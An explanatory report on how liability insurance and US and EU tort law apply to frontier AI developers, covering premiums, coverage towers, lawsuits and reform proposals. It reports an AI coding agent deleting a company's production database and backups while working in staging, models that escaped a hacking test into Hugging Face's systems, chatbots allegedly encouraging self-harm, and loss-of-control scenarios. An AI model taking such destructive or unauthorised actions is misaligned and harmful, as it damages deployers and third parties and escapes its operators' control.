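# Insurance and Liability for Frontier AI Developers

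## How liability insurance works and what frontier AI developers might owe

Under a liability insurance policy, the insurer pays damages that the policyholder owes to other people. Doctors, carmakers and nuclear plant operators buy this insurance, and so do AI developers, whose exposure is growing as businesses let AI systems write software, advise customers and move money with little supervision. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. They might owe damages for many modest failures, or for a single failure too large for any insurer to cover.

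### The parties

The developer trains the model and usually sells access to it. Another company may build a product on the model, such as a coding agent. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as changing files or placing orders, as well as answer questions. A deployer is a business that uses the model in its own products or operations, and a user is the person who gives the model instructions. Third parties have no contract with the developer or the deployer. For example, if a criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital is a third party. Insurers often use the term more broadly, for anyone outside the insurance contract, including customers. The narrower sense matters for AI because third parties in that sense have never agreed to any terms of service.

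The policyholder pays the insurer a premium, and the insurer takes on part of the policyholder's risk. A broker works for the customer to find cover, though the insurer pays the broker's commission. Underwriting is the work of examining applicants and deciding terms and price. An insurer can delegate it to a managing general agent, a specialist firm that issues policies on the insurer's behalf. Managing general agents are common in new lines of business, where insurers lack the technical knowledge. Insurers can buy insurance of their own from reinsurers.

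### Deployment losses and catastrophes

Deployment losses arise from ordinary use of AI and include wrong advice, defamation, lost data, unauthorised transactions and injury to a user. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with one call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Some rental firms then could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page adds that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the software meant for testing, and had used an access credential with broad powers. Railway later restored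 the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported, so the harm was mostly disruption.

In this case, Anthropic was the developer and PocketOS the deployer, with the maker of Cursor between them. The drivers at the rental desk were third parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, contacted lawyers. Who owes whom is open to dispute, because PocketOS could blame the model developer, the agent's maker or the cloud provider, and each of those companies could blame another, or blame PocketOS for leaving a powerful credential where the agent could access it.

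Other deployment losses have been smaller or far worse. Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented. Two families sued Character.AI, a platform for role-play with chatbots, after the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 13-year-old. Character.AI and its partner Google settled both suits on undisclosed terms without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate for AI* (March 2026). The same article describes a California jury's award of $6 million to a young woman for the mental harm Instagram and YouTube had done her as a child. That case concerned social media, and an appeal court could still overturn the award. But sixty-seven awards of that size would total about $400 million, so a developer could owe a very large sum from everyday use alone.

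Catastrophic losses would come from rarer events: a mass cyberattack, a biological attack that a model helped someone to carry out, the failure of critical infrastructure, or loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Insurers call losses "catastrophic" from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars upwards, while people who write about AI policy usually mean far more. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, keep the insurers' usage and call events "societal-scale" when they would cost more than about $50 billion. For scale, they put the direct health-related losses of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States alone at over $10 trillion. They expect that private insurers could manage losses in the low tens of billions, though with strain, and they think governments would have to cover most of the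 losses beyond that. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for AI agents and has a commercial interest in this market, and the co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Premiums, and two ways they go wrong

Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1 per cent chance, every year, of a $10 million loss. An insurer that covers them all expects ten losses, or $100 million. It must therefore collect $100,000 from each firm, plus something for its expenses, its profit and the capital it holds against a bad year. If the losses are independent of one another, more than twenty will occur in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer can promise each firm $10 million while holding only a small fraction of the $10 billion it has promised in total. (The arithmetic collapses if one faulty model sits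 behind all 1,000 policies.)

That premium matches each firm's risk only if the firms are alike. Suppose half are careful and have a 0.5 per cent chance of loss, while the careless half have a 1.5 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, but a careful firm now pays $100,000 to cover an expected loss of $50,000, and may decide to go without insurance. As careful firms leave, the average risk among the remaining firms rises and the insurer has to raise the premium, until it covers only careless firms at $150,000 each. This is adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell risks apart. It does not always happen. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of consumers in which anxious people buy cover and overconfident people do not, which can leave the insurer with lower-risk customers. It is unclear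 whether companies behave this way.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, suppose a developer could spend $1 million on extra safety testing that would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. The testing would reduce expected yearly losses by $1.5 million, so an uninsured developer would have good reason to pay for it. A fully insured developer would gain nothing from it unless the insurer noticed the testing and charged a lower premium.

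One remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. With a $10 million deductible, the test saves the developer $300,000 (3 per cent of $10 million), which is still too little to justify the cost. The other $1.2 million of the saving goes to the insurer. If the insurer can verify the test and use some of that saving to lower the premium by, say, $800,000, the developer will run it. Insurers can also monitor their customers, make safety practices a condition of cover, or refuse claims from those who break the terms. All of these measures cost money and need expertise. Trout observes that the temptation to take less care grows with the amount of cover.

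### What a policy promises

First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, while liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others. For PocketOS, the cost of rebuilding its records and the income it lost in the meantime would be first-party losses. A claim by a rental firm that had to turn drivers away would fall under its liability insurance. One accident often produces both kinds of loss, but a company may be insured against only one.

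Most American businesses start with commercial general liability insurance. The most common wording is CG 00 01, a standard form drafted by the Insurance Services Office, which writes model policies for insurers. *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020), a training course from the insurer Argo Group, sets out the form's parts. The first covers bodily injury and property damage, the second covers a list of other wrongs that includes libel and breach of privacy, and the third pays small medical bills. The form excludes some risks that a business can insure under another policy, such as injuries to its own workers, and some that insurers prefer not to carry at all, such as war or harm that the policyholder intended. It also excludes electronic data and defines property damage as damage to tangible property or the loss of its use, so a business would probably need a different policy to cover a claim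 over a deleted database.

The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. A sample policy in Argo Group's course has a limit of $1 million for any one accident and $2 million for all accidents in a year involving the policyholder's products. If one product caused three separate million-dollar injuries in a year, the policyholder would have to pay for the third. The insurer must also defend the policyholder in court, and under this policy legal fees do not count toward the limit. The duty to defend ends once judgments and settlements have used up the limit.

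Under an "occurrence" policy, the insurer at the time of the harm has to pay, even if the victim sues years later. CG 00 01 is an occurrence form, but general liability cover also comes in a "claims-made" version, as PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Coverage Form* (2014) notes. Under a claims-made policy, the claim must arrive during the policy period. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines these policies as requiring the event to fall within the period too, although many insurers agree to cover events back to some earlier date.

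If a chatbot injures a user in 2026 and the user sues in 2028, a developer with occurrence cover claims on its 2026 policy. A developer with claims-made cover claims on its 2028 policy, which applies only if it reaches back to 2026. The difference matters when a technology changes quickly, because an insurer that sells occurrence cover may be paying in 2030 for risks it priced in 2026, whereas one that sells claims-made cover can raise the price or add an AI exclusion at each renewal. A developer with claims-made cover may therefore lose its cover for harm that has already happened but for which nobody has yet sued.

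### A $400 million judgment

No single insurer wants to risk several hundred million dollars on one customer, so large companies buy a coverage tower, a stack of policies in which each starts paying when the one below runs out. Under the standard form for an upper layer, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Coverage Form* (2011), the insurer pays losses "in excess of the 'retained limit'", the amount that the policyholder and the lower layers must pay first. Upper layers usually cost less per dollar of coverage because few losses reach them.

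Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $400 million. The developer has a $10 million deductible and, above it, a $300 million tower of three policies.

| Part of the judgment | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | Developer | $10 million |
| $10 million to $35 million | Primary insurer | $25 million |
| $35 million to $110 million | First excess insurer | $75 million |
| $110 million to $310 million | Second excess insurer | $200 million |
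| $310 million to $400 million | Developer | $90 million |

The insurers pay $300 million and the developer pays $100 million. If the developer does not have the last $90 million, some victims receive no compensation.

The example treats the deductible as a self-insured retention, which, as Trout and colleagues explain, sits outside the policy limit. An ordinary deductible can count towards the limit instead. If it did here, the tower would pay $290 million and the developer $110 million, which is $10 million more than the developer pays in the example.

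The second excess insurer could buy excess-of-loss reinsurance to cover part of its $200 million. It might pay the first $20 million of that amount, for example, and the reinsurer would pay the rest. The developer and the victims would not normally deal with the reinsurer. But reinsurers have considerable influence over what insurers can sell, because an insurer that cannot pass on most of a $200 million layer may not offer it.

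### Why the law decides what the insurer pays

Liability insurance pays when the policyholder owes somebody money, unlike fire insurance, which pays when a building burns. The CG 00 01 policy form covers only sums that the policyholder becomes "legally obligated to pay as damages". Argo Group points out that this does not require a court ruling, so an insurer can also pay a settlement, like the ones Character.AI and Google reached, as long as there is a legal claim behind it.

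The same disaster can therefore cost the same insurers $300 million or almost nothing, depending on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care owes no damages, and its insurers pay only for its defence. Under strict liability, the developer owes the $400 million judgment however careful it was, and its insurers pay the tower's full $300 million. If a statute makes only the deployer liable to victims, the claim goes to the deployer's insurers.

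Contracts also affect who bears a loss. A developer can cap what it owes its customers in its terms of service, though the cap does not bind people outside the contract. It can also take on liability by promising to cover customers' losses if, for example, someone sues them over a model's output. CG 00 01 has an exclusion for liability that a business assumes by contract, so a developer that makes such promises may need other cover for them. To price a developer's liability, an insurer has to predict how courts will rule and how contracts will divide losses, as well as how often the model will fail.

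Some harms may leave no one legally liable. Trout thinks that under current law, courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it would be so hard to establish which agents caused the damage. The developers' liability insurers would then owe no damages, however large the loss, and victims would have to rely on first-party insurance or the government.

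## When existing law makes a developer pay

Most claims against AI developers in the United States rest on tort law, the largely judge-made rules on civil wrongs, which vary by state. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 such cases. The best-known cases have settled or are still at an early stage, so insurers must rely mostly on rulings about whether a case may go ahead. In those rulings, the judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy.

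### Negligence

A person suing a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

A company generally owes a duty to anyone its conduct exposes to physical injury, including strangers. Whether it must also protect people from a criminal who uses its product is much less clear. In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and shot six others. Prosecutors later reviewed the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Curley, *OpenAI Says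 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). The claimants amended their suits, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

*Tarasoff* is a helpful precedent for such claimants. In that 1976 case, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who has reason to think a patient will attack someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient, while a chatbot company's staff never see most conversations. The ruling also does not bind courts in Florida.

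A crime by someone else can also break the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm. Courts usually find the chain unbroken, however, if the conduct was careless because it created a risk of that crime. A hotel that leaves its guests' keys on an open counter, for example, can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Frontier developers publish assessments of whether their models could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, so they would find it hard to argue afterwards that nobody could have foreseen such misuse.

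The victim may never have used the product. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court and his sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to throw out his estate's suit because hers covered the same events. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, partly because a design that led to her death might raise different questions from one that led to his. The ruling was procedural, and neither estate has yet had to prove its case.

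**What counts as reasonable care.** Judges often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under it, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A developer that skips $1 million of safety testing is negligent if the testing would have cut other people's expected losses by $1.5 million, but not if the testing would have cost $2 million. Nobody has a reliable probability for the worst risks of frontier AI, so a court would probably rely on expert witnesses and on what other developers do.

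However, following common practice is not always enough to avoid liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that the tug lost. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, already carry legal force. This may overstate their effect, since a jury could find a developer careless even if it followed the standard, or careful even if it did not.

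Breaking a safety statute can also expose a developer to liability. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not give victims a right to sue over a broken framework, but they might cite the breach in a negligence suit. Breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person, a doctrine called negligence per se. Four of the early suits against OpenAI use it, citing California's criminal law against aiding suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). SB 53 would be less useful to such claimants because it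 covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A developer can offer its compliance with good practice as evidence of reasonable care, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments arguing for a larger role for liability in AI policy. But a claimant can use a promise the developer broke. Several states suing OpenAI cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). This gives developers a legal reason to publish only commitments they are sure they can keep.

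The claimant must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This can be hard to prove because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and even its developer may be unable to explain a particular answer. The developer also holds most of the records that would help, so the claimant must first get far enough in court to demand them.

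Assigning liability is harder still when several firms contributed to the loss. In the PocketOS case, in which an AI agent deleted a small company's database, the model's developer, the agent's maker, the cloud provider and PocketOS itself all made choices without which the deletion might not have happened. A court can hold several firms liable for one loss. In some states the claimant may then collect the whole sum from any one of them, while in others each pays only its share. California's Supreme Court went further in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters had fired carelessly and one had hit the claimant, but nobody knew which. The court required each hunter to prove that his shot was not the one that hit. This rule helps a victim who can bring every suspect to court and show that all of them were careless, but it is of little use when a thousand interacting agents were involved.

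**Losses without physical damage.** Courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for income they lost when thousands of residents moved away. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because it saw no clear way to limit who could claim, since the businesses' suppliers had lost income too. A car-rental firm that turned drivers away because PocketOS had lost its bookings could face the same obstacle. Most victims of a cyberattack that shut down payments across a country could face it too, so a developer's liability might be far smaller than the losses.

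### Product liability

A claimant who sues over a defective product must prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. The defect may lie in the design, in how the maker built a particular item, or in a failure to warn. Disputes over AI are mostly about design, and courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweighed its benefits, which courts often judge by comparing it with a safer alternative. In practice, the second test can be much like negligence. Florida relies on both tests in its suit against OpenAI.

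Judges must first decide whether a chatbot is a product, since product liability law does not generally cover services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling that software can be a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent long periods talking to role-play chatbots on Character.AI's app. The company argued that software is not a product because it is not a tangible good. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't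 Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A claim that an app lacks age checks fits that rule easily. But designing a language model largely consists of training it to produce certain kinds of expression, so it is hard to separate defects in its design from the ideas it expresses.

The judge let the wrongful death, negligence and product claims proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She also kept Google in the case because of its alleged part in developing the technology. This matters to frontier developers because their models often run inside other companies' products. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and that integration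 made the product defective.

*Garcia* will not resolve these questions. The companies agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case in January 2026, as The Daily Record reported in *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). No jury heard the evidence, and the trial judge's earlier ruling does not bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like that ruling might give claimants false hope.

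In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used as a study aid, encouraged him to harm himself. They also allege that OpenAI already had technology to stop conversations about copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If they prove this, they can present it to the jury as a safer alternative design. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that Raine misused the product. In many states a jury can reduce damages if the victim was partly at fault.

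In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other cases and paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the group. OpenAI still disputes in other courts that ChatGPT can be a product, as it did in the Florida State University cases, which Field (2026) covered in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

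A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must prove that the maker knew or should have known of a danger, and that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. Chatbots already carry notices that they can make mistakes, but these do not warn parents that a child may become dependent on the product. An on-screen warning also cannot protect someone like Suzanne Adams, who was not the user.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

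Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a summary of tort law that judges often rely on, this rule applies only to activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

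Ordinary chatbots would almost certainly fail the second condition. Training or testing the most capable models might meet it, since only a few companies do so. The first condition would then be the main difficulty, because a developer could argue that better safeguards would make the activity safe enough. In a 1990 case about a toxic chemical leak from a railway car, a federal appeals court declined to impose strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. A claimant would therefore have to argue that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe, and might quote the developers' own warnings in support. Some scholars want courts or legislatures to apply the doctrine to AI, but a developer's insurer today should probably treat that as unlikely.

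### False statements, Section 230 and free speech

A person or business can sue over a false and damaging statement without proving physical harm. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, had allegedly included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River over its sales practices. He had sued other companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result and has sought at least $110 million.

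A business that lost customers because of an AI system's false statement could have a stronger case than Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it, ChatGPT had warned of possible errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss.

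American websites are usually protected from such claims when their users write the offending text. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

A developer can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, at a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. The opposing argument is that the model composes new sentences, which makes the developer at least partly responsible for them. The wording of Section 230 supports this second view, and its original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, share it. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, also cites a Moody's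 Analytics report suggesting that Section 230 may be less useful to AI companies because they contribute materially to the content. Google would have better protection if its summary had copied a false sentence from a website than if it had combined true sentences into a false one.

Even if Section 230 covered generated text, it might not block a suit over a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim concerned Snap's own design and not anyone's message.

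Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Character.AI did so in *Garcia*, but the judge was not prepared to decide at that early stage that the output was speech. FIRE argues that broad liability would push developers to withhold useful information on subjects like medicine and home repairs, though it accepts that the answer may differ for an agent that takes actions in the world.

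### Consumer law and the states' suits

State attorneys general can avoid many of these obstacles by suing under consumer-protection statutes. In Florida, the state only has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, not that a particular answer caused a particular injury.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it could encourage self-harm, help violent people and give false information. The state adds claims for negligence, gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance (interference with a right the public shares). It also names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as a defendant.

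A Florida court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If the court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion, though a judge would probably impose far less. A liability policy that covers only damages may not cover penalties or the cost of court-ordered changes to a product.

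OpenAI moved the case to federal court because Florida had cited a federal law on children's privacy. A federal judge sent it back in September, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Later that month Florida asked the state court for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to WLRN.

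On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers and much of their text, but each state filed in its own courts, so courts in nine states, including Florida, may rule differently. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also object to its collection of children's data. They want damages, penalties and changes to ChatGPT, according to a Reuters story in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They have also asked the courts to stop OpenAI's work on self-improving AI until the company can make sure that such systems will act in keeping with human values. Neither OpenAI nor its insurers could satisfy such an order by paying money.

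### When the victim is a stranger: Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Common Dreams reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and no customer, deployer or criminal user was involved who could share the blame.

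In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would find causation unusually easy to prove, because OpenAI has said that its models were responsible. Breach would depend on how well OpenAI had contained and monitored the test, and a court would expect more care from a company that had deliberately weakened a safeguard. Damages would be harder to establish, because the cost of investigating an intrusion and securing a network might count as pure economic loss. Hugging Face would have a better claim if it could show damage to its systems or data.

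The other routes have gaps too. Product liability applies to products that a company supplies commercially, and OpenAI was not selling the weakened versions that it tested. The test was unusual and might count as abnormally dangerous, but it caused no known physical harm. The federal hacking statute lets victims sue over intentional unauthorised access, but it rules out claims for negligent software design. In the summer of 2026 a federal appeals court held that under this statute a person, not an AI agent, does the accessing, and Techdirt noted that the challenge is to work out which person. An engineer who started the test without meaning it to reach Hugging Face may have lacked the necessary intent.

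Hugging Face's chief executive responded by thanking OpenAI for its collaboration, but state officials have applied legal pressure. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, demanding that it preserve its records and stop such tests until it showed it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*. Alabama then issued a subpoena, and Iowa's October suit includes a separate claim over testing autonomous agents. If the models had instead disabled a hospital and patients had died, their families could have brought an ordinary negligence claim for physical harm, and OpenAI would have had far fewer defences.

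### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. American judges are still debating whether it is one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so models already on sale by then mostly stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them.

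A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes the proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. The developer of a defective component, which may include an AI model, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a liable company owes the victim.

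The directive covers a much narrower range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A family in the Raines' position could sue under it, but PocketOS and Hugging Face could not because they are companies.

For other claims, victims in Europe must rely on each country's own negligence law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, so a business harmed by the same model in two countries may face quite different burdens of proof.

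### What contracts can change

Developers and their business customers can agree in advance how to divide many losses. A developer's standard terms commonly cap what it owes a customer at about a year's fees. Developers also give indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. Customers can also indemnify a developer against claims that arise from how they used its model.

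Courts don't enforce every such term. Many refuse to let a company escape liability for gross negligence, and children can usually withdraw from contracts. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's terms are unfair to consumers because OpenAI offers them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. In Europe, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to victims under the new directive.

Third parties are not part of the contract between a developer and a deployer, which is why Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is particularly strong when third parties are harmed. Suppose a deployer pays a developer $200,000 a year under a contract that caps the developer's liability at that amount. A model error costs the deployer $3 million and also injures a passer-by. The deployer can recover at most $200,000. The passer-by sues the developer and wins $5 million, and the cap does not apply to that award.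 If the deployer had agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer could demand the $5 million from the deployer. But if the deployer had only $1 million left and no insurance, the developer would have to pay the other $4 million.

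## Proposals to change the liability rules for catastrophic harm

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a developer with $50 billion has the same amount at stake whether its model causes $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion. Under current law, it may owe nothing if victims cannot prove carelessness. Several scholars and legislators have proposed special rules for catastrophes, some of which would make developers pay more, while others would shield them from liability.

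Scholars disagree about how much liability law can achieve. In 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that lawsuits are one of several ways to make developers careful, and should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deserves the main role because it directly addresses the core problem that developers create risks for other people. Weil and Arnold later compared liability to a carbon price. They argued that a government cannot tax AI risk directly because nobody can measure it in advance, but a court can make developers pay for harm after it happens.

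### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules adapted from the law on nuclear accidents. After a "Critical AI Occurrence", only the developer of the model would be liable to third parties. It would have to compensate them up to a fixed cap, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Developers would have to insure this liability.

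Trout defines a Critical AI Occurrence as an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. A statute would need a more exact definition, and Trout's suggested criteria include a monetary threshold, a specific kind of technical failure, a type of threat such as a biological weapon, and the target, such as critical infrastructure. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did too little known damage to meet a high monetary threshold. The break-in might still count under a rule that covered any model that escapes from a test, in which case Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness. If the statute left the trigger vague, the parties would argue about whether an event "easily could have" been a catastrophe instead of whether the developer was careless.

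Strict liability would make it simpler for insurers to price cover. To price cover for negligence, an insurer has to estimate both the chance of a disaster and the chance that a jury will find the developer careless, with almost no past verdicts to go on. Under Trout's rule, most arguments about the developer's or the victim's care would no longer matter, although the developer could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Insurers would pay claims more often, but they could raise premiums to cover this, and Trout cites research showing that they already charge extra when they are unsure of a risk.

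Exclusive liability, also called channelled liability, stops one disaster from producing claims on many policies. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $1 billion in any one AI disaster. If victims can sue the developer, the cloud provider, the agent's maker and the deployer, and the insurer covers all four, it can offer each only $250 million of coverage. If only the developer can be held liable, the insurer can offer it the full $1 billion. The four companies also then have no reason to spend money arguing in court over who was at fault.

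The main benefit of a legal cap on liability is that a developer can insure everything it might owe at a premium it can afford. The insurer's own need for a cap is less obvious, since the policy limit normally fixes the most it will pay. But a cap can also protect the insurer, because an American insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle a claim within the policy limit may have to pay the whole judgment.

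A developer whose liability is capped might ignore any damage beyond the cap. Trout answers that bankruptcy already works as a cap, and usually a lower one. If a developer can pay $30 billion before it fails, a $50 billion cap with compulsory insurance makes more money available for claims than unlimited liability does. This argument holds only if the cap is above what the developer could pay. Trout also thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less AI work without making them more careful, but gives no data for this. In later work, Trout treats about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could mostly cover, so a $200 billion cap would leave the developer or the government to pay most of it.

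Exclusive liability also gives deployers less reason to be careful. A power company could connect an agent to its control room with nobody supervising it, and the company would owe the victims nothing if the agent caused a catastrophe. Trout cites economic research suggesting that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more than their customers. That seems right for a model that evades its operators' control, but much less so for the power company, which could have had someone supervise the agent.

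The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter controls on AI, agrees with Trout about strict liability but wants more defendants. In a summary of its model bill on strict liability, the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, 2026). *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a second model bill from the institute, would make developers liable as manufacturers and allow joint and several liability along the supply chain, so that a victim could collect the full sum from any liable company. This would help victims when one of the companies was bankrupt, but an insurer would again have to divide its capacity among all the companies.

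Other scholars would keep negligence. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan gives it a qualified defence as the most general and flexible claim in the common law. But if a catastrophe happened despite reasonable care, the victims would bear the whole loss.

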